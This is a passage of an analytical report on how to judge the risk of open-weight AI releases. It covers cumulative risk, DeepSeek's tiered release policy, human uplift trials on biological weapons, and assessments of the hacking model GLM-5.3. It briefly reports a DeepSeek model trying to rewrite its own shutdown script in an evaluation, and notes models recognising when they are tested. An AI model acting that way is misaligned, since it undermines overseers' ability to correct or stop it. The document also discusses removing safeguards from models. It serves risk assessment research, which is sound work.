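|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5th | 127.6 | 6.1 | 27.6 |
| 9th | 155.1 | 7.4 | 55.1 |
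| 10th | 162.9 | 7.8 | 62.9 |

A developer that rejects any model adding more than 10% to the previous total would approve all ten, but one that allows at most 25% above the pre-AI total would stop at the fifth.

Although each increase is 5%, the number of units added also grows with each release, which is another reason to state increases in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends this with its comparison of heart attacks and shark attacks. A cap of 5 units per release would have allowed the first model but not the second. However, such a cap only slows the accumulation, since ten releases that each add 5 units still add 50.

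Noisy tests make the problem worse because an increase of 5% could easily fall within a test's margin of error, as most of the differences between gpt-oss and its open rivals in biology did. If ten successive models each brought a 5% increase, every assessor could correctly report no significant difference from the previous model, yet the total increase would be 63%.

The AI safety researcher David Krueger points out in *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a company can reduce the marginal risk of each release by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps. He also notes that total risk rises faster when several companies release models at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. For a developer with no rivals to compare itself with, he writes, a rule could instead allow a certain rate of increase in risk, but he has not seen anyone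 propose that.

### Why the baseline for open models only rises

If a closed model proves too dangerous, its provider can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it, and the baseline for later models falls again. An open model stays in the baseline permanently. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its distributors eventually withdrew the image model after people found that it could generate child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate.

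Removable safeguards create another way for harm to go uncounted. In the earlier example, altered copies of existing models led to 109 units of harm, and a new model with its safeguards removed would raise that to 112. Suppose the developer tests the new model only as released. Its refusals hold, so misusers have no reason to switch to it, and the developer reports an added risk of 0. Then someone removes the refusals and shares the result, and harm rises to 112. The next developer includes those altered copies to make its baseline realistic, which sets the baseline at 112. It too tests its own model only as released and reports 0. Neither assessment counts the 3 added units as new risk, because they arose after the first assessment and were already in the baseline for the second.

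Testing every new model with its safeguards removed would correct this error, because the first developer would report the 3 units. But such increases would still accumulate. Each open release would permanently raise the level of harm against which people judge the next one, and so lower the standard it has to meet.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, singles out open-weight releases for this reason. It argues that developers cannot base such a release on a comparison with their own previous one, and that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. Risk grows exponentially if each developer allows itself a percentage increase, as in the table, and steadily if each allows itself a fixed number of units.

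The Berkeley recommendations say that comparing a new model with other available models, and not only with the web, can be valuable for estimating the marginal risk of one release. But they favour comparing people with AI assistance to people without it when deciding what risk is intolerable. An assessor can make both comparisons, provided the report states the purpose of each result.

### Matching a rival's weaker safeguards

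Several company policies allow weaker safeguards or more risk when a rival's model is less protected. Williams and colleagues at GovAI list three things a company would have to verify before claiming that matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged.

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival's model must first establish that the model has the dangerous capability. Companies find this hard even for their own models, and a rival may publicly exaggerate what its model can do. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it lowers its safeguards for no good reason.

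Next, the company must establish that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Two companies can get equivalent protection from different methods, and companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that a company may tend to overrate its own protections and underrate everyone else's.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do this, it has to define "meaningful" and estimate how far it could lower each safeguard before the increase became meaningful. The safety frameworks don't explain how companies carry out any of these steps. If a company had an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

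This is less difficult when the rival's model is open. Anyone can download it and test its abilities, and if people can easily remove its refusals, its safeguards are almost certainly weak. The final step is still hard, because attackers who know only the famous closed model may never find the open one, and the number of accidents grows with the number of users.

Even perfect verification would not prevent two further problems that Williams and colleagues describe. In a "race to the bottom", one company weakens its safeguards and others follow so as not to fall behind, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. In the "boiling frog" case, many companies each weaken their safeguards by a small, defensible amount, and nobody notices the combined effect. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep". An outside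 review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), marked Google DeepMind down on how it defines its risk tolerance, because the third version of its framework allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

Other industries rarely judge safety by comparison with rivals. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor's crashes had killed more people. European transport regulation does use a relative standard, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the standard moves towards safety, whereas a new open model adds to those already available.

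The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow a narrower comparison. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a company consider existing open models when deciding how well to protect its own weights from theft. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues are less sure whether the code allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

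### Krueger's objection and a commenter's calculation

Krueger objects to the concept of marginal risk, at least as an institutional standard. He imagines a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. He also argues that if developers judge only their own contributions, nobody works towards the agreement that would keep all of them from taking unacceptable risks.

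The analogy works well for accidents. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic over a year, and two together have about a 21% chance. It works less well for misuse, because someone who already has an altered copy of a capable model gains little from a second one that is no better.

Krueger also argued that because only three to ten developers build the most advanced AI, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He doubted that a tenth of the total would be acceptable if the total were an unacceptable chance of human extinction.

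A commenter answered with a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of having made the AI safe. Then:

risk with three developers = (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

risk with two developers = (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Most of the risk comes from the first developer, who alone would create a risk of 72%.

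Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and added a footnote to the post. He replied, correctly, that it is more accurate when the risks are small. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building such an AI, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total. His footnote adds that the estimate was also too high because developers use similar technology, so if one of them fails, the others probably will too. But more developers also mean more competition, which may lead all of them to take greater risks.

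The commenter's calculation shows that Krueger's arithmetic is wrong but strengthens his main complaint. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points of risk, given the other two. Those contributions total 8.64 points, while the actual risk is 89.28%, so more than 80 points would appear in none of the three assessments. The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of coordination, which would be needed to reduce those 80 points.

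Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold every mine liable anyway. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, for example when several models contribute to sexual images of a real person, but they don't offer a full legal analysis.

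### Risk models that start from a world without AI

Two methods papers from December 2025 show how to measure against a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the baseline, which is the risk without language models, from the historical frequency of harmful events, incident reports and expert judgment. At least one expert reviews each scenario in full. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this approach to scenarios such as phishing, data theft and ransomware attacks on small businesses. In that paper, marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI.

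An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Without AI, criminals attempt 200 ransomware attacks a year on a group of firms. They get into the network 20% of the time, lock the firm's data in 25% of those cases, and cause $100,000 of damage each time they succeed. The expected annual damage is 200 × 0.20 × 0.25 × $100,000 = $1 million. With today's models, the criminals make 300 attempts and get in 30% of the time, which raises the damage to $2.25 million. A new model would let them get in 33% of the time, raising the damage to $2.475 million.

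The new model raises the total by $225,000, or 10%, compared with today's models, which leaves it $1.475 million, or almost 150%, higher than in a world without AI. The developer needs the smaller figure to estimate what withholding the model would achieve, while a regulator needs the larger one to decide whether firms need better defences or whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk.

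A no-AI baseline becomes harder to estimate over time. Recent crime statistics include attacks carried out with AI, so analysts have to rely on older records or guess what attackers would have done without AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, since people can't lose control of an AI that doesn't exist. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly favors using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for harms that AI creates. For harms that AI creates, the risk without AI is zero, so a limit on the increase over that baseline is the same as an absolute limit.

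*CENTRY* (2026) proposes an absolute limit in the form of a risk budget. It defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour and limits how much each component of the system may contribute to that risk. It updates the estimates continually from observations of the system in use. This suits a hosted model better than an open one, because nobody can observe most copies of a downloaded model. After publication, the developer would have to keep to the budget without knowing how much of it people had used.

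*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established industries have explicit methods for determining how much risk is tolerable, while AI developers usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. A capability threshold is less direct, but it can still work as a fixed standard if it doesn't move when rivals improve. OpenAI's "High" level in biology, for example, depends on how much a model could help novices, and a rival's release doesn't change the definition.

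### DeepSeek's tiers for open releases

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, and proposes tiers of openness tied to demonstrated safety. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues took a step in this direction by matching scrutiny to how a release compares with the best closed models. Under their approach, a release that exceeds those models warrants the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. This threshold also moves, because a model that would have exceeded the best closed models one year may fall below them the next.

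DeepSeek adopted a more detailed system the following month. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) describes at length. DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares the model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it a tier in each area.

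| Tier | Model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that leaves a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

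Rating each area separately is sensible because a model can trail others in average score and still lead in one dangerous field, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

The tiers are relative, because their boundaries move as other developers release models. The red-line analysis is absolute. It assesses how close the model's remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, regardless of what anyone else has released. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must also record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release, which is close to what Alaga and Chen ask for.

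The system has a gap at L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis. Suppose the red line for some harm is 150 units a year, and a rival has published an open model that leads to 155. A new DeepSeek model that would lead to 152 on its own falls into L1 because it is weaker than the rival's. A general rule against releasing any model whose remaining risk DeepSeek judges unacceptable might still stop it. The substitution argument implies that publishing the model would add little misuse, but accidents and combinations of models would add to a total already past the line.

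DeepSeek also runs tests without "guardrails" on every model it plans to publish. According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the company switches off the safeguards in its own service to approximate what people get when they download the weights. The term "guardrails" could mislead, because the model's trained refusals are part of the weights and stay in place during these tests. The tests therefore cover the model as released, but not a version with its safeguards removed, which someone else could soon produce.

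Switching off a hosted service's safeguards can change a model's test results a lot. ChinaTechNews reported that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing the hosted service with its filters on would have badly understated how often a downloaded copy does this.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the policy. The company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The committee can invite outside experts. Liu also notes that commercial interests may conflict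 with rules that a company writes and enforces for itself.

### Hard to measure, and hard to do alone

Defenders of marginal risk reply that total risk is often impossible to calculate. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Because the correct outcomes are often unknown or too expensive to establish, it compares the new system with the old one. This method applies less directly to open releases, which don't remove the older models.

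This reply is much stronger against an absolute limit than against a fixed baseline. An assessor doesn't need to know the total risk to make a comparison with a world without AI, though this takes more guesswork than comparing two models on the same test. An absolute limit also requires testers to attack the model more thoroughly, because any ability they miss directly reduces the safety margin. Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes testers more likely to miss abilities.

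The other reply is that restraint by one developer may change little. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, because safeguards take time and money and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. In the table, harm reaches 162.9 units after the tenth release. A developer that withholds an eleventh model prevents an increase of about 8 units but does not reduce the existing harm. Withholding the model prevents even less if another company soon publishes an equivalent one.

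Developers can misuse this argument, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies consider their competitors' expected future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two developers could each justify publishing a model by saying the other was about to, even though neither would have gone first.

A limit on total risk is mainly useful to those who can reduce it, such as governments or developers acting together. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Providers of closed models could do so by tightening their safeguards together. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on open models that people have already downloaded, so the reduction would have to come from other defences, such as fixing software flaws faster. Restrictions on open releases therefore have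 to begin well before total risk reaches the limit.

One developer's restraint matters most when its model would be clearly ahead of every other open model, because misusers then have no equal substitute. DeepSeek's upper tiers cover these releases, and both a moving baseline and a fixed one give reasons for caution about them.

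## Which version of the model human uplift trials have tested

OpenAI's "High" level in biology depends on how much a model could help a novice, which is hard to judge by testing the model on its own. The most direct way to measure this is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Researchers have run several since 2023, mostly on biological weapons. Nearly all compared the model with web search, but they differed in whether the model would refuse to help.

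### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the misusers they are worried about, such as students with little laboratory experience, and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms. One arm gets the model and the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know which arm a person was in score the results. Because chance decides who gets the model, the two groups should be alike in other ways. If p is the success rate with a given set of tools, then:

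uplift = p(internet and model) − p(internet)

The result of an uplift trial can be negative, since a model can mislead people or waste their time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

The result also depends on which version of the model participants get. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of people complete a harmful task with the internet alone, and 30% do so with a model that answers all their questions. The released version refuses most of those questions, so people search the web instead, and only 14% succeed. Refusals therefore reduce the uplift from 20 percentage points to 4.

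Researchers can keep refusals from affecting the result by giving participants a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or by choosing a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one, such as growing ordinary cells in a laboratory. The released version and the version without safeguards should give similar results on a harmless task.

Many of these trials were also small, which reduces their statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. When power is low, researchers will often find no statistically significant difference even if the model helps.

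### Three early trials, three conditions

Gopal and colleagues ran the earliest of these studies on an open-weight model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), they asked 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend they wanted the 1918 influenza virus as a weapon, make that intention obvious, and work out how feasible it would be to obtain. The participants could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2, one as released and one altered to refuse less. The released version usually refused, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information.

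This was not an uplift trial in the strict sense, because every participant used a model. Kapoor and colleagues criticized the study for having no internet-only comparison and for not examining attacks on closed models. Both criticisms concern the comparison baseline. Without a control group, the study can't be used to estimate how much the model added to what participants could have found by searching. It is still useful evidence about the tested version, because the same people used both versions for the same purpose, and Llama 2's refusals made a large difference to what they got from it.

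*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a controlled trial run by RAND, an American research institute. The 12 main teams, of three people each, spent seven weeks planning a biological attack. Four teams served as the control group and had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023, with their safeguards on. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability.

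The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better.

One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to web search. Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why those users scored so close to the internet-only teams. The other chatbot was more willing to discuss an attack, but one team needed four or five attempts to get some answers. The trial therefore tested the chatbots as released, and it provides little evidence about how much the same models could have helped with their safeguards removed.

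The researchers added one team of people skilled at getting past safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. This is weak evidence that removing refusals would have helped, because the team got its biology mainly from carefully reading scientific papers. Also, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the joint discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

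OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledges that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. The biologists had both more expertise and a version of the model without refusals, so nobody can tell which was responsible for their larger gain. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by giving some students the research version and some biologists the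 standard one.

OpenAI suggests that its conclusion may have been less reassuring than RAND's partly because its trial used the research version. But the trials also differed in length, scoring and whether people worked in teams, so this explanation remains a guess. People who cite the two trials together as evidence that early language models added little to web search are combining results for different versions.

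### Newer models in the laboratory

By early 2025, models had become much better at biology tests. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. One group had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other had the internet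 with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

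The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm would complete the core tasks. At the actual rate of 6.6%, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a completion rate of about 12% with AI). The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a modest benefit remains plausible.

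The safety classifiers that the companies normally run were off during the trial, but the models presumably kept their trained refusals. This is roughly the condition of an open-weight model that someone runs without altering it. Refusals probably mattered little because the tasks looked like ordinary laboratory work. The participants' main difficulty was wrong answers, especially incorrect DNA sequences. Both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource.

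A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also used a harmless task. Staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The pilot had at most ten participants, far too few to estimate uplift precisely.

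### Trials on the computer

Models have helped people much more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. The others could not use AI.

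AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. On a virology test, people with AI averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% without AI and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. One weakness compared with the laboratory trial is that the ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order.

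These models had their normal safeguards, yet 89.6% of the participants who used them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models had less reason to refuse participants who were answering test questions than people openly planning an attack. For questions like these, uplift would probably have been similar with refusals removed.

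The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. A more experienced user could probably have got more out of the same models, whether or not the models refused some requests.

The computer and laboratory trials used some of the same models, so the difference in results must come largely from the tasks and how the researchers measured success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. A model that is very helpful with planning may still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work.

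AI developers also run uplift trials before releasing a model. Anthropic's early trials, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, had only around eight to ten participants. They found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD biologists. Those with access to a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic was already using a low-refusal version of Claude to test for dangerous abilities by early 2025, so these trials probably didn't measure the version that customers get.

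### A result that changed after safety training

The largest trial is Amazon's, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others planned without the model, then revised their plans with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

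The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both for people who wrote a plan with the model and for those who revised one with it. The model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the chemical part of the trial, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert-level or better, but the model provided no material uplift. Grading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to measure what people can do with them.

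After the trial, the company trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filter. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The second result is the relevant one for a model that people can use only through the company's service. If a developer published the weights of such a model, nobody could rely on the filter or the new refusals, and the first result would be the better guide to deliberate misuse. Even the first result might be too low, because a model can refuse some requests before a company finishes its safety training.

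### Control groups without AI

None of these controlled trials gave its control group an open-weight model. The control groups had the web or only a search engine, and the newer trials blocked AI tools. The trials therefore measured uplift against a world without AI, the fixed baseline that Google DeepMind and others use to define dangerous capabilities. But a person who can't get the new model can download an older one.

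In November 2026, the American developer Reflection AI judged the release of its first open-weight model, Beam, by whether it added risk beyond what comparable open models already create (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). To assess biological weapons risk, the company compared Beam with 12 other open models on automated tests. On a molecular biology test, Beam answered 48.5% of the questions correctly and came eighth, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came first with 59.3%. These scores don't measure what people can do with the models.

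Refusals could easily distort a human trial of the same models. The released version of Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection AI's own tests. If participants used that version, a low score could mean that Beam has little relevant knowledge, or only that it refused requests.

| Trial | Participants | Version tested | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 | Llama 2 as released, and altered to refuse less | None | Much more help from the altered version, no estimate of uplift |
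| Mouton and colleagues | 36, in 12 main teams | Two chatbots with safeguards on | Internet | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | 100 | GPT-4 without refusals for biologists, standard GPT-4 for students | Internet | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Closed models with the providers' classifiers off | Internet without AI | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks, not significant |
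| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several models with safeguards on | Internet without AI | About 17% accuracy against 5% |
| Anthropic, for Claude Mythos Preview | 33 | Claude, probably with few refusals | Internet | 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | An unreleased model before further safety training | Search engine | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

A trial that uses web search as its baseline can still be informative about an open release. As long as older models don't make people worse at the task, the new model's uplift over them can't be greater than its uplift over the web alone. If a large trial found almost no uplift from a version with its safeguards removed, that would be good evidence that the release adds little to that kind of misuse, whatever the older models can do.

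The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier invented example, the safeguards-removed version raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%. If 25% of people would succeed with an altered copy of an existing open model, the release adds only 5 of those points. If no existing model helps, the release adds all 20.

A trial that compares the released version with web search gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on marginal uplift. Refusals make the estimate too low, while leaving older models out of the control group makes it too high. In the example, this trial would measure an uplift of 4 points, which is close to the correct figure of 5 by coincidence. If an altered copy of the best existing model raised the success rate to only 12%, the trial would still measure 4 points, but the correct figure would be 18.

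The trials of closed models are also indirect evidence about the baseline. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the models that Hong and colleagues studied in mid-2025 are a rough guide to what people could download by mid-2026. If a similar open model now gives novices only modest help in the laboratory, the baseline for laboratory work is not very high, and a much better new model could add a lot.

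### A trial for one open release

To measure what one open release adds, a trial would give one arm the new model with its safeguards removed and the other arm the best existing open model, altered in the same way. Both arms would have internet access and the same software tools, training in using AI, and time. The researchers would also need to check that removing the safeguards had not damaged either model.

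Strictly, people in the first arm should have the older model too, because it stays online after the release. The trial would then also detect any extra harm people could do by combining the two models.

A third arm, in which participants use only the internet, would provide a fixed baseline for those who prefer one. If success rates were 10% with the internet alone, 25% with the existing model and 30% with the new one, the release would add 5 percentage points, and open models together would have added 20. A single trial could then inform both the developer's decision about this release and a regulator's view of the total increase.

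The main obstacle is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual significance level, researchers need about 60 people in each arm. To detect a rise from 25% to 30%, they need about 1,250. The difference between two good models is much smaller than the difference between a good model and web search, and no trial so far has been nearly large enough to detect it.

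Some trial designs need fewer people. Researchers can score partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did by tracking 22 separate steps, so that unfinished tasks also provide data. They can also have each person use both models on different tasks, in random order, which removes much of the variation between people. Either approach should be more informative than a simple count of successes.

The developer should also decide beforehand how much uplift would be too much, and release the model only if the trial can rule out an effect of that size. Otherwise a small trial would nearly always favour release, because almost any difference between two groups of ten people could be due to chance.

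Uplift may also differ between groups of users, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting it separately by level of expertise. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack practical skills, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more. A trial with undergraduates would not detect these differences.

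Running such a trial in a laboratory for every release would be impractical. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks of daily sessions, and the results came out six months later. A developer could start with a planning exercise lasting a day or two, like Amazon's, and move to the laboratory only if the version without safeguards helped people clearly more than the existing open model did. This would save time but could miss a model that is no better at helping people plan but much better at helping them fix failed experiments.

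## GLM-5.3, a release on which the positions disagree

Uplift trials have mostly concerned biological weapons. For hacking, the evidence comes mainly from tests of the models themselves. In August 2026, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is good at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended. In tests, it succeeds at this almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic concluded from the tests that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly strengthened attackers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed, replying that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked.

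### A launch with a two-week delay

Z.AI announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI warned that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first. It also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

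Z.AI developed this ability deliberately by training the model on practice hacking tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which was released in June. Most of the difference between the two models therefore probably comes from about two months of further training.

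Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen describe three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusals learned in training were sure to come with the weights.

### Four assessments in six weeks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but judged it to be about four months behind the leading US systems.

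Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed in Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which followed on 29 September. They described the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, gives the detailed figures from both assessments in *Open weights, no brakes*.

In October the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. Japan's AI Safety Institute published the last of the four assessments on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes that assessment at length.

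Three of the four used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits code, and a tool runs it and scores how much control the code gains, from 0 to 16. A score of 16 means the code can make the program run anything the attacker wants.

| Assessor | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, partial credit | 61.1% | 100% for the best US score |
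| CAISI | ExploitGym, another exploit-writing test | 9.4% | 44.4% for the best US score |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% for Mythos Preview, 0% for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a similar but not identical set |
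| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per task, partial credit | 8.34 of 16 points | 3.37 for GLM-5.2, 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 |

CAISI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models, but they compared it with different closed models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. GLM-5.3 came out just over four months later and roughly matched it, which fits CAISI's estimate of the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a somewhat longer lag on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

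The six-exploit difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which is better. Even if all the attempts were independent, the gap of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, because the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of 41 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

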